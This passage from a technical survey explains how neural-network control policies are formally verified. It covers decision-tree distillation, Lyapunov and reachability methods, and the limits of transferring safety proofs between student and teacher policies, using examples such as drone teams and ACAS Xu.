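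For example, suppose a single measurement x changes at the rate −x + x³, and let V = x². The rate of change of V is 2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²), which is negative when x is between −1 and 1 but not 0. The system therefore settles at 0 from any starting point between −1 and 1, but from x = 2 it moves further away from 0. The set of starting states from which a system settles is its region of attraction.

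Bastani and colleagues first tried to verify a tree extracted from a cart-pole network, using the version of the task that doesn't require the cart to move right. Neither the tree nor the network was stable despite a perfect score, so the researchers could not prove stability.

Bastani and colleagues therefore switched to a teacher from control theory, the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). For a system with linear equations, LQR calculates the feedback rule that minimises a quadratic penalty on deviation from the target and on effort. This rule is stable in the linear model. They used an iterative version that handles nonlinear equations, and plain LQR close to the target. The student was again a three-node tree, but each leaf contained a linear formula for the force instead of a fixed action.

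Near the target, only one leaf is active, so the tree behaves as a single linear controller. Bastani and colleagues approximated the equations of motion by polynomials of degree 5 and used sum-of-squares optimisation, which proves that a polynomial is never negative by rewriting it as a sum of squares. This method took 3.9 seconds to establish a region of attraction that includes every state whose measurements are all within 0.03 of zero. A search that checked the region piece by piece ran for more than ten minutes and verified a region with 10⁻¹⁵ of the volume of the first.

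The general method keeps the part of the linear controller's region that lies inside the active leaf. But strictly, the whole set V ≤ ρ has to fit inside the leaf, because otherwise a run could cross into another leaf, where a different formula applies, while V was still falling.

Distillation trains the tree only to imitate its teacher, so it gives no reason to expect a property that the teacher lacks. The tree can also lose a property that the teacher has, as the Pong tree lost the network's ability to return a ball from near the edge. Even the tree copied from LQR needed its own proof, because LQR's guarantee covers LQR's actions, which the tree only approximates.

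### Robustness checks on trees

Robustness, which doesn't depend on the environment, is easier to check. When each test in a tree compares one measurement with a threshold, every leaf covers a box of states. Computing the distance from a state to each box with a different action and taking the smallest gives how far the state can shift before the action changes. For the thermostat rule at 23 °C, this distance is 3 degrees.

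Bastani and colleagues ran this check at five random states of their 769-node tree for Atari Pong. Each check took under 2.9 seconds, and the safe shifts ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. The DAgger tree with the same score, about ten times as large, took 36 to 40 seconds per state. They also trained a separate network on the same seven inputs and checked it with Reluplex, a leading network verifier of the time. Four states took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds, and the fifth had not finished after an hour. Reluplex also located the nearest change of action only to within 0.1, compared with 0.00001 for the tree.

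### Verifying the network itself

Those timings are from 2018, and network verifiers have improved a lot since then. The best ones combine bound propagation with branch and bound. The verifier encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, so it doesn't have to consider both cases of every unit. For example, if the input z lies between −1 and 1, the output max(0, z) lies between 0 and (z + 1)/2. Lines are easy to combine from layer to layer, and they give upper and lower limits on the network's output. If the limits are too loose, the verifier splits the problem into z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0, where the unit is exactly a straight line, and tries again on each part. Graphics processors (GPUs) can work on many parts at once.

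Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 tools did on standard problems. Three of the benchmarks concern control:

| Benchmark | What the verifier has to settle | Problems | Tools that settled all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Whether aircraft collision-avoidance networks give acceptable advice across ranges of inputs | 186 | 3 |
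| LSNC-ReLU | Whether a Lyapunov function decreases for a quadrotor with a neural controller | 80 | 2 |
| cersyve | Whether learned safety certificates hold over the whole state space | 12 | 3 |

When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 neurons each, some problems took days and some never finished. The time limit in 2026 was 116 seconds per problem. The 2018 gap between trees and networks in robustness checking would therefore probably be much smaller today.

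The tools' results varied more on stability. The two successful tools proved 68 of the quadrotor claims and refuted the other 12. Only two other tools solved any of these problems, and they found counterexamples but no proofs. The quadrotor model in this benchmark is also a small ReLU network, trained to approximate the equations of motion, so the proofs apply to that approximation.

Verifiers can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer in the main track that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one such answer. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its makers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning built largely by prompting an AI model. The organisers' longer-term goal is for tools to produce a proof that others can check whenever they report that a property holds.

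### Learning the certificate along with the controller

The Lyapunov function can itself be a neural network. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) credits Ya-Chien Chang and colleagues with popularising joint training of a controller and its Lyapunov function. Training on sampled states produces a candidate, and a solver then searches the whole region for a state where one of the conditions fails. Any such state goes into the training data, and the cycle repeats until the solver proves that none exist. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes the same method of training a candidate and checking it with a solver for other requirements and for systems with random behaviour. The learned certificate does not have to be trusted in advance, because the solver checks it against the full model.

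The final check can be slow. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), checking that the Lyapunov function decreases for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane took one to two hours on a CPU and five to eight minutes on a GPU. dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear formulas, timed out after an hour in two of four trials on a much simpler inverted pendulum. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses a network that is positive away from the target by construction, so there are fewer conditions to prove. It leaves higher-dimensional systems to future work.

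### Following the whole loop step by step

Reachability tools work without a certificate. They compute a set guaranteed to contain every state the system could be in after one step, then after two, and so on. If these sets avoid the bad states and end inside the goal, the controller is correct for that number of steps. But each set is slightly too large, and the excess can accumulate until the proof fails even though the controller is safe.

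*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) introduces CLIPPER, a tool that encloses the equations of motion between piecewise-linear bounds, as Bastani and colleagues had suggested for cart-pole. It then propagates bounds through the equations and the network together. The paper compares CLIPPER with five other tools on 12 standard control problems. The requirement holds in eight of them, and CLIPPER proved it in six. CLIPPER took half a second on an adaptive cruise control problem with 50 steps and 14 minutes on a navigation problem with 30 steps. No tool solved the other two of the eight, a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a spacecraft docking task. The environment model in these comparisons moves in discrete time steps, so a proof does not automatically cover the continuous motion between steps.

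Manganaris and colleagues observe that this kind of analysis has worked mostly on small simulated systems. Many verifiers also accept only shallow or moderately deep feedforward networks, while the newest robot policies use transformers and diffusion models.

### When to extract and when to verify the network

Verifying the network directly avoids the losses that come from copying it into a tree. On harder tasks, a tree may get much less reward than its teacher, as VIPER's tree did on LunarLander, and a tree with fixed actions at its leaves cannot produce smoothly varying forces. If the developer plans to deploy the network, the proof also applies to the policy that will run.

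In practice, though, the network often has to be retrained before it can be verified. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) explains why verification after ordinary training tends to fail. The network may be unsafe. Even if it is safe, an exact proof may take too long, and a faster method may give bounds that are too loose. The paper's method computes the reachable sets during training and adjusts the controller to improve them. Verifying the network itself then means designing a network for verification, which is similar to extracting a tree.

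Extraction makes most sense when a small tree performs well and the environment is simple enough to write down exactly. The Pong proof used a general-purpose solver, took seconds, and produced a counterexample that a person could trace to one region of the tree. These advantages shrink as the tree grows. The robustness check, for example, slowed roughly in proportion to the number of nodes. Extraction also doesn't simplify the environment, so checking can stay slow even for a tree as small as Chang and colleagues' three-leaf tree.

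### Distilling into a network that is easier to verify

The student can also be another network that a verifier can handle. In *Towards Verification-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Neural-Network Controlled Systems*, Fan, Huang and colleagues made the student smoother than its teacher. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L. If the input changes by a distance d, the output changes by at most L times d.

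The ReachNN verifier replaces the network with a polynomial and bounds the error by sampling the network on a grid. Between grid points, the error can grow in proportion to the network's Lipschitz constant times the grid spacing. A student with half the Lipschitz constant can therefore use twice the spacing for the same error bound, which for a controller with three inputs means an eighth as many points.

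Fan and colleagues trained the student to reduce both its difference from the teacher and its Lipschitz constant. When the two goals are compatible, each training update follows a direction halfway between the directions that improve each one. When the goals conflict, they prioritized matching the teacher until the error was small enough, and then reducing the Lipschitz constant. They tested the method on a car that has to steer around an obstacle and reach a target after 40 steps. All three controllers had the same design, with two hidden layers of 20 neurons.

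| Controller | Lipschitz constant | ReachNN's result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 244.3 | Undecided, stopped at step 15 | 13 hours |
| Student | 100.0 | Undecided, stopped at step 34 | 3.8 hours |
| Smoother student | 13.1 | Proved for all 40 steps | 1.3 hours |

Simulated runs of all three controllers reached the target safely, so the main benefit of smoothing was that it made the proof possible. That benefit depended on the verifier, since a similar reduction extended another tool, Verisig, from 6 steps of analysis to 18 but did not produce a proof. The smoothest student also turned more slowly than its teacher and passed closer to the obstacle, so the proof covers a controller that behaves differently from the teacher.

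*Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning* (Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) uses student networks whose hidden units each combine true-or-false conditions with AND or OR. A final layer adds up weighted votes for each action. The 26 tasks included stacking blocks and driving a truck along an icy route. A policy counted as safe if no possible run reached a failure state before the goal.

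With a limit of 24 hours per task, the verifier reached a verdict on 5 of the teachers, 12 of the students trained to choose the teacher's action, and 16 of the 26 students trained to reproduce the teacher's scores for all actions. In one case, verification time fell from 22,528 seconds to 43. Most of the verdicts were "unsafe", however. Of the students trained on scores, 4 were found safe and 12 unsafe. That whole group reached the goal in 57% of test runs on average, compared with 83% for the teachers. Students trained only on the chosen action reached it in 82%, but just one was proved safe.

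In one transport task, the verifier proved the student safe and its teacher unsafe, so a copy can be safer than the original. Selection may have contributed, because Putrich and colleagues trained several students per task and prioritized those that passed verification.

Both studies verified the student from scratch and did not prove how closely it follows the teacher. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) includes a proof of this kind for two neural networks that predict how a system moves. The smaller network, which has five layers of 128 neurons, was trained to replace the larger one. Proving that their outputs never differ by more than 0.6 took 89 hours.

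## Whether a proof about the tree covers the network

A developer who has verified a tree may still want to deploy the network, which often performs better. The proof then has to carry over from the student to its teacher. The tempting argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A proof shows that the tree is safe.
2. The tree chooses the same action as the network in nearly all states.
3. Therefore the network is safe, or nearly so.

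The conclusion doesn't follow, because premise 2 counts single decisions and safety depends on whole runs. A run contains many decisions, and one bad decision can cause a failure or take the network into states that the tree never reaches, where the tree's proof doesn't apply. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) make the related point that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe as errors compound over a long run.

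The thermostat example shows that a network can agree with a safe rule on almost every step of the rule's runs and still fail in 10% of its own. The network copies the rule except between 19.0 and 19.2 degrees, where it leaves the heater off. Suppose a run lasts 200 minutes and starts anywhere from 19 to 21 degrees with equal probability. In 10% of runs, the room starts inside that range and the network lets it fall below 19. Under the rule, the same room warms up and leaves the range within two steps, so the two policies disagree in only 0.075% of steps over all the rule's runs.

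### From disagreements per step to failures per run

In a valid version of the argument, both policies start in the same state and encounter the same random events. As long as they choose the same actions, they pass through the same states. The network can therefore fail only in runs where the tree fails or the two choose different actions at some point.

Let εₜ be the probability that the network would disagree with the tree in the state that the tree reaches at step t. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Over H steps this gives

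P(the two policies part) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_H = H·ε,

where ε is the average disagreement rate per step. It follows that

p(network fails) ≤ p(tree fails) + H·ε.

For the thermostat, H·ε is 200 × 0.075%, or 15%. Only 10% of runs contain a disagreement; H·ε is higher because some runs contain two and the sum counts both.

The rate ε must be measured on complete runs of either policy, with the starting states and environment that the proof covers. Foster and colleagues prove that the probability of at least one disagreement in a run is the same whichever policy is in control. In the thermostat example, it is 10%. But the rate of disagreement per step can differ a lot between the two policies' runs. The network keeps returning to the strip, so on its own runs it disagrees with the rule in about 5% of steps. H·ε is then about 10, which is useless as a bound on a probability. Counting runs that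 contain a disagreement, instead of steps, avoids this problem. An agreement rate over evenly spaced temperatures, or over a dataset that VIPER has reweighted, cannot be used in the formula.

If each of N agents disagrees with its own tree at rate ε, the chance that at least one disagrees at a given step can be as high as N·ε, so the bound grows to p(tree fails) + N·H·ε. The bound has to include every agent, even when the failure is a collision between two of them, because one agent's move can change what the others observe and do next.

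### The bound applied to a team of drones

Farooq and Iqbal studied five simulated drones that must capture three targets on a 20-by-20 grid within 200 steps. At each step, a drone stays put or moves one cell, and sends one of 128 messages to any drone within 8 cells. Farooq and Iqbal distilled each drone's network into a decision tree that uses 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target. On 20,000 held-out decisions, these trees agreed with the networks 97.9% of the time. Trees that used only the raw observations agreed 78.2% of the time.

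They then translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, and checked 18 properties. Sixteen held, including all five safety properties. The probability of a collision was 0.3%, below the 1% limit. The two that failed were capturing all three targets in time (43.8%, with 50% required) and dividing up roles (68.8%, with 75% required).

Farooq and Iqbal state the H·ε bound without a factor for the number of drones. With ε = 0.021 and H = 200, it adds 4.2 to the collision probability. They acknowledge that this makes the bound uninformative, since no probability exceeds 1. The 4.2 is the expected number of disagreements per drone in a full-length run, or 21 for the whole team.

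Refined versions of the bound are also too weak to be useful. Runs end early when the team captures every target, and *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) discusses bounds that replace H with the expected number of steps until the outcome is decided. The networks succeed in 73.8% of runs. Even if all of those ended immediately, the average run would last 52 steps and the bound would still add 1.1 for a single drone. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) proves a bound of 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ, which here equals 98.6%. That bound also requires the two systems' transition probabilities to be within ε of each other in every state, which an agreement rate can't establish because it is an average.

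The bound can guarantee a collision probability under 1% for the network only if it adds less than 0.7 percentage points to the tree's 0.3%. For one drone, the disagreement rate ε would have to be below 0.007/200, or 0.0035%, about one decision in 29,000. The actual rate is 600 times higher. For a team of five, each drone's rate would have to be below 0.0007%. Deeper trees would not reach these rates, since increasing the depth from 15 to 20 raised agreement only to 98.3%.

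The amount of data is less of an obstacle. If n independent trials produce no errors, the error probability is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence, so showing that the rate is at most 0.0035% takes about 86,000 error-free trials. Decisions within a run are not independent, so it is safer to count whole runs. About 430 full-length runs without a disagreement by any drone would be enough. Simulating that many runs is easy, but these trees would produce about 21 disagreements in each.

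### What PRISM actually checked

Premise 1 has gaps of its own, because the model that PRISM checked differs from the five trees flying together:

| In the simulated team | In the checked model | Reported evidence on the effect |
|---|---|---|
| A tree always takes the action at its leaf | It takes that action with a probability that averages 0.94, and otherwise a random one | Removing the randomness lowers the collision figure from 0.3% to 0.25% |
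| Drones outside the checked pair follow their policies | They move at random, with probabilities estimated from 1,000 runs in 48 types of situation | Halving the data shifts the collision figure by 0.08 points |
| All drones interact at once | PRISM checks pairs, and the pairs' collision probabilities are added up | For three drones, the sum is 0.12% and a joint check gives 0.10% |
| A network weighs incoming messages by continuous attention values | A lookup table gives one of four levels | The table matches the network 96.2% of the time |

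Adding up the pairs can only overstate the risk, provided each pair's figure is right. Farooq and Iqbal don't claim that the other approximations err on the safe side. They also make a mistake in their worst-case estimate for seven drones. They allow an error of 0.08 percentage points for each of 21 pairs and conclude that the sum stays well below the 1% limit, but the errors alone add up to 1.68 points. The estimate is probably too pessimistic, since the 0.08 was a change in the total, not in one pair's figure.

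The starting states are unclear too. If each drone started in a random cell independently of the others, two of the five would share a cell in about 2.5% of runs, far more than the reported 0.3% collision probability. The model must therefore exclude such starts or not count them as collisions.

To fix this, they propose replacing the estimated probabilities with 99% confidence intervals, and expect the verified collision bound to rise to about 0.8%. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) uses the same type of interval but divides the allowed error among the intervals, so that all of them are correct at once with the stated confidence. For 48 situations and 99% overall confidence, each interval would need a confidence of about 99.98%.

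Such intervals could make the model of the other drones conservative, but they would not make a proof about the tree cover the network. Suppose a deterministic network takes the tree's action in 94% of the states at some leaf. An interval around 94% describes the average over the leaf, but it is wrong for each of the remaining states, where the network never takes the tree's action.

### Simulating the network instead

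Since the bound is useless here, Farooq and Iqbal rely on simulation. They ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes and compared six properties with PRISM's results:

| Property | Tree model | Network | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drones collide | 0.3% | 0.2% | At most 1% |
| A drone violates the boundary | 2.1% | 1.8% | At most 5% |
| Drones always keep their minimum distance | 97.2% | 97.8% | At least 95% |
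| The team captures at least one target | 97.8% | 98.4% | At least 95% |
| The team captures all targets | 43.8% | 48.2% | At least 50% |
| Drones coordinate a capture | 82.4% | 86.1% | At least 75% |

The safety figures differ by at most 0.6 points and the others by up to 4.4. The comparison leaves out two of the five safety properties (deadlock and loss of connection) and ten of the other thirteen properties. All six differences exceed the simulation's margin of error, so the tree model and the networks behave differently. The networks did better in all six comparisons, but the method does not guarantee this.

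The simulation is good evidence by itself. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) treats each run as a yes-or-no trial, so standard binomial confidence intervals apply, and finds that some existing tools use unsound intervals. Farooq and Iqbal used bootstrap resampling, which is approximate and would be misleading if no run had ended in a collision, because every resample would then give a collision rate of zero. With 20 collisions in 10,000 runs, an exact 95% interval for the rate is 0.12% to 0.31%, still far below the limit.

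A similar gap exists in work on controllers that use cameras. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replaces the camera with a generative model and verifies the resulting system. The paper states that the guarantees hold for this surrogate system and that only measurements link the surrogate to the real camera.

### Are the disagreements harmless?

One reply is that disagreements matter little if they occur away from danger. Farooq and Iqbal report that 68% of them happen where a drone has at least three neighbours within message range, and only 7% within two cells of another drone. They think this explains why the safety figures match so closely.

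The 7% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all states lies that close to another drone. If that share is also 7%, disagreements are just as common at that distance as elsewhere. The 7% is also not small, since it means about 1.5 of the 21 disagreements in a full-length run. A disagreement further away can also put a drone on a collision course several steps later.

Ross and colleagues use an identity to measure the loss from each wrong action. With failure probability in place of return, the same identity relates the networks' failure probability exactly to the trees'. Let F(s, a) be the probability of a later failure if the team takes joint action a in state s and the trees control it from then on. The harm of a disagreement is F for the networks' action minus F for the trees' action. The networks' failure probability equals the trees' plus the expected total harm over a run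 controlled by the networks. Harm is negative when the networks choose the better action.

With 21 disagreements per run, the average harm would have to be at most 0.033 points to keep collisions under 1%. The developer could test the reply directly by using a model checker to compute F for each state of a small enough model, then looking up the harm of each disagreement in simulated runs. Farooq and Iqbal don't report such a test, though they suggest, as future work, bounds based on where disagreements occur.

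### What the tree's proof adds

The tree's proof adds almost nothing to the simulation as evidence that the networks collide in fewer than 1% of runs from the tested starts. About 300 runs without a collision would support that claim with 95% confidence. Supporting it through the tree's proof takes about 430 runs in which the networks never disagree with the tree, even harmlessly, and the proof must also be correct.

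The comparison is the same for rarer failures. To show that the failure probability is below q, direct simulation needs about 3/q failure-free runs, and the route through the tree needs 3/(q − p) disagreement-free runs, where p is the tree's failure probability. The second number is never smaller. But the route through the tree has one advantage. If the two policies almost never disagree, every property of a run carries over from the tree to the network, including properties nobody had thought of during testing. Proving that the two policies stay close, instead of sampling runs, would also avoid these limits. The next section covers such proofs.

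A student's proof can add more when the comparison measures distance instead of agreement. Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Dimensions*, verified networks that control a system from camera images, which have too many inputs for the usual tools. They trained small student networks that read the physical state directly, and then took four steps for each region of starting states:

1. Compute a set that contains every state the student can reach.
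2. Run the student and the teacher from the same 60 random starts, and record the largest distance between them in each run.
3. Take the 58th smallest of these distances, which a new run will stay within with probability at least 95%.
4. Enlarge the student's set by that distance, and check that the enlarged set lies inside the goal.

On an inverted pendulum, this method with four students verified 79% of the regions that were safe in simulation, while a purely statistical analysis of the teacher verified 66%. On a task where a car has to climb a hill, the figures were 72% and 47%. Using proofs about the students therefore verified more than statistics alone, although with a single student the method verified only 47% on the pendulum. The method suits systems in which a slightly different force leads to a slightly different position, unlike the drones' grid, where a different move puts the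 drone in a different cell.

Some networks, like the taxi networks, can be checked directly, without a student. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) checks a treatment network this way, within a model built from about 17,000 patient records. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (2025) extends the method to several networks, provided that they take turns and see the full state. It therefore doesn't apply to the drones, which move simultaneously and see only part of the state.

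The tree model may be most useful for finding weaknesses in the networks. Simulation from random starts estimates an average and can miss a small group of dangerous starts. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) chose starts in which the agents' predictions of their shared reward differed sharply. This exposed more failures than random testing in most of their test settings. Their method needs a separate value estimate from each agent, which the drones' training method does not usually provide. A model checker could instead rank starts by the trees' collision probability, and the developer could run the networks from the worst ones. Any collision found this way would come from running the networks themselves, so the developer would not need to show that results for the trees carry over to the networks.

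The developer could also deploy the trees instead of the network. That lowers the reported chance of capturing all three targets by 4.4 percentage points. The 2.1% disagreement rate would no longer matter for safety, but the trees would still differ from PRISM's model.

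## Output-error bounds and bisimulation

An agreement rate is an average, so it is usually too weak to transfer a proof from one policy to another. Three stronger relations can do so. The strongest is that the two policies give identical outputs in every state. A weaker one is that their outputs differ by at most a proved amount in every state. The weakest is that the student behaves almost the same in the real environment as in a simplified model that a model checker can analyse.

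### Identical outputs everywhere

Two policies are equivalent if they choose the same action in every possible state. Any proof about the behaviour of one then also covers the other. Some methods, such as Chang and colleagues' conversion of networks to trees, guarantee equivalence by construction. For a trained student, a solver has to prove that the two policies never choose different actions in the same state.

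Testing can't replace this proof. Suppose a network thermostat follows the 20-degree rule except in a strip 0.001 degrees wide just above 19 degrees, where it leaves the heater off. A room that starts in the strip falls below 19 degrees. But a test at 10,000 random temperatures from 10 to 30 degrees has a 61% chance of missing the strip, in which case the measured agreement is 100%.

Trained copies are rarely equivalent to their teachers, because training shifts the boundaries between actions a little. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) studies this problem for classifiers, which pick the highest-scoring class just as many policies pick the highest-scoring action. Two classifiers are Top-1 equivalent if they pick the same class for every input. The paper shows that differential verification, which bounds the difference between two networks directly, does not help to prove this.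 It proposes a weaker relation, δ-Top-1 equivalence, which requires that wherever one network's confidence in its choice is at least δ, the other makes the same choice. For a policy, such a proof would not cover states near a boundary between two actions, so a safety argument would have to show separately that either action is acceptable there.

### Outputs within a proved distance

For a controller that outputs numbers, such as a steering angle, the natural relation is a limit on the worst-case error. If f_L is a large network, f_S a small one and X a set of inputs, the worst-case error is

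ε = the largest value of ‖f_L(x) − f_S(x)‖ over all x in X.

Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, call two networks approximately bisimilar with precision ε when their outputs never differ by more than ε. They compute it in four steps:

1. Place the two networks side by side in one merged network and feed both the same input.
2. If the small network has fewer layers, add layers that pass its values on unchanged.
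3. Add a final layer that subtracts the small network's output from the large network's.
4. Use a verifier to compute a set that contains every output of the merged network for inputs in X. The largest value in this set is the error bound.

Merging the networks lets the verifier use the fact that both receive the same input. If we only knew that each network's output lies between 0 and 1, we would have to allow a difference of up to 1, even for two identical networks. *SimCert* (2026), which aims to provide probabilistic certificates for compressed networks, also analyzes both networks together. It propagates the differences between their weights from layer to layer and obtains error bounds that are linear in the input.

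These computations can be slow. In *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, the proof comparing a network of 4.2 million parameters with a copy of about 67,000 took 89 hours.

An error bound can also guarantee that the student and teacher choose the same discrete action in some states. If every score of the student is within ε of the teacher's, the two choose the same action wherever the teacher's best score leads the next by more than 2ε. For example, if ε is 0.1 and the teacher scores two actions at 5.0 and 4.7, the student scores the first at least 4.9 and the second at most 4.8, so both choose the first.

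### Why "safe" carries over and "unsafe" may not

Once ε is known, an engineer can verify the large network without analysing it again. The verifier computes the set of outputs the small network can produce, enlarges it by ε in every direction, and checks the property on the enlarged set. Every output of the large network lies in that set, so if the set satisfies the property, the large network does too.

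Suppose both networks compute a speed, the limit is 10 metres per second, and ε is 0.5. The verdict depends on the highest speed that the small network produces:

| Small network's highest speed | Possible highest speed of the large network | Verdict on the large network |
|---|---|---|
| 9.2 | 8.7 to 9.7 | Safe |
| 9.8 | 9.3 to 10.3 | Undecided |
| 10.3 | 9.8 to 10.8 | Undecided |
| 10.7 | 10.2 to 11.2 | Unsafe |

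At 10.3, the small network breaks the limit, but the large one may not. An "unsafe" verdict carries over to the large network only when the small network breaks the limit by more than ε on an actual input. In the undecided cases, the engineer can run the large network on the small network's worst input. If the large network breaks the limit there, it is unsafe; otherwise it remains undecided, because another input might still break the limit.

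Xiang and Shao tested the method on 27 of the ACAS Xu networks, which engineers trained to replace a large lookup table of collision-avoidance advice. Each original has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and each compressed copy has two layers of 10. Verifying the compressed copies proved that 18 of the originals meet one of the standard safety requirements for these networks and left nine undecided.

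Direct verification showed that six of the nine were safe and three were unsafe. The six safe networks had the largest errors of all 27, from 0.037 to 0.184, while errors in the 18 settled cases were at most 0.026. A closer copy might therefore have settled those six. The three unsafe networks had errors below 0.007, but even a perfect copy could not have proved them safe, and Xiang and Shao did not use the rule for carrying over an "unsafe" verdict.

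Checking all 27 compressed copies took 13 seconds, compared with 2,238 seconds for the originals. However, the nine undecided networks took 1,792 of the 2,238 seconds, so checking the copies first and then those nine originals saves only about a fifth of the time. Xiang and Shao don't list how long it took to compute ε, which requires analysing a merged network that contains the original. The method should save more time when an engineer checks many properties over the same inputs, since all the properties can use the same ε.

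### From one output to a whole run

These results concern single outputs. Despite its name, the "approximate bisimulation" relation doesn't involve an environment, and small differences between actions can accumulate. If two controllers set speeds that differ by 0.1 metres per second and nothing corrects the difference, their positions can be 5 metres apart after 50 seconds.

Xiang and Shao (2023), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems*, account for the environment by computing reachable sets step by step. At each step they enlarge the small controller's set of outputs by the error bound ρ before computing the next set of states. The reachable sets then also contain every state the large controller can reach, provided ρ bounds the error for every input that occurs along the way. They report a significant reduction in verification time on an adaptive cruise control system.

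One of the paper's formulas mistakenly enlarges the small network's outputs by ρ/2, when the definition of ρ requires the full ρ. If the large network always outputs 1 and the small one always outputs 0, then ρ is 1. Enlarging 0 by one half gives the range from −0.5 to 0.5, which does not contain the large network's output. A safety proof that used the printed formula could therefore miss states that the system reaches under the large network.

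### Learning a model that a checker can analyse

The methods described so far need equations of motion to prove anything about a run. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) assumes only that the agent can act in the environment and record what happens. Its method learns a small finite model together with the student policy, then bounds the difference between the model and the real environment.

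The underlying idea is bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels and rewards, and each action has the same probability of leading from either state to any given group of bisimilar states. In a maze where the colour of the walls has no effect, two states that differ only in colour are bisimilar. Bisimilar states have the same return and the same probability of reaching a goal or a failure. A bisimulation distance extends this to states that behave only approximately alike. It is zero for bisimilar states and limits how much the values of any two states can differ.

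The method of Delgrange and colleagues has three main parts:

- An encoder φ maps each real state to one of finitely many latent states. The first paper used between 512 and 65,536.
- A latent MDP gives the rewards R̄ and transition probabilities P̄ for the latent states.
- A distilled policy chooses an action from the latent state. If the real actions are continuous, another learned function converts the latent action into a real one.

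A model checker analyses the distilled policy in the latent MDP. When the same policy runs in the real environment, the encoder first translates each state. The guarantee therefore covers the encoder and the distilled policy together, but not the teacher network.

### The two losses and the bound

Two losses measure how far the latent MDP is from the real environment:

L_R = average of |R(s, a) − R̄(φ(s), a)|

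L_P = average distance between φP(·|s, a) and P̄(·|φ(s), a).

L_R is the average difference between the real rewards and the latent model's rewards. L_P is the average distance between the real distribution of the next latent state and the one the latent model predicts. For a finite model, this distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of states. Both averages weight states by how often the distilled policy visits them in the long run, which is given by its stationary distribution.

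To see how L_P limits the error in a failure probability, let G be the average gap between the real and latent values. These values are discounted, so a failure after t steps counts for γᵗ. One step later, the gap has two sources. The latent model may predict the wrong next state, which adds at most L_P. The values from the next state onwards may also differ, and the average of that difference is again G, because a stationary distribution stays the same from one step to the next. This gives G ≤ γ(L_P + G), and therefore

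G ≤ γ·L_P/(1−γ).

With γ = 0.99, the factor γ/(1−γ) is 99. It multiplies the model's errors, just as the number of steps H multiplies disagreements between policies in the H·ε bound. For returns, the bound is (L_R + γ·K·L_P)/(1−γ), where K limits how much the latent values can vary.

Delgrange and colleagues estimate both losses by running the distilled policy. At each step, they look up the probability that the latent model gave to the latent state that came next, and subtract it from 1. The average of these differences estimates an upper limit on L_P. Estimating this limit to within 0.01 with 99.5% confidence takes about 33,400 steps. A guarantee that an estimate is within a stated error, with a stated confidence, is called probably approximately correct (PAC).

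The upper limit can be much larger than L_P. If a fair coin flip determines the next latent state and the model gives each outcome probability 0.5, L_P is 0 but the upper limit is 0.5.

The bound applies to three properties: the discounted probability of reaching a set of states, the discounted probability of reaching them while avoiding failures, and discounted return. The theorems rely on three assumptions. The environment must be ergodic, so that long runs settle into one stationary distribution. This is a mild condition for episodic tasks, because the environment resets after each episode. Rewards must lie between −½ and ½, which rescaling can ensure. The encoder must also preserve labels, so that it never merges a failure state with a safe one. Delgrange and colleagues ensure this by copying the labels into the latent state.

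### What the experiments support

In the first version, a variational autoencoder learned the encoder, model and policy from the teacher's runs. An autoencoder is a network that compresses data and then reconstructs it. Without special training schedules, this one tended to map all states to one or two latent states. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, replaced it with a method that minimises the losses directly and also penalises differences in long-run behaviour between the teacher and the distilled policy. The new method distilled policies up to ten times faster. The distilled policies matched their teachers' returns and sometimes exceeded them.

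They then computed the discounted probability of failure in each latent model with γ = 0.99. Multiplying L_P by 99 gives the error that the bound allows:

| Task | Latent states | L_P (PAC estimate) | Failure value in latent model | Error allowed by the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 512 | 0.400 | 0.032 | 39.6 |
| Mountain car | 1,024 | 0.382 | 0 | 37.8 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.649 | 0.002 | 64.3 |
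| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.131 | 0.070 | 13.0 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.540 | 0.035 | 53.4 |

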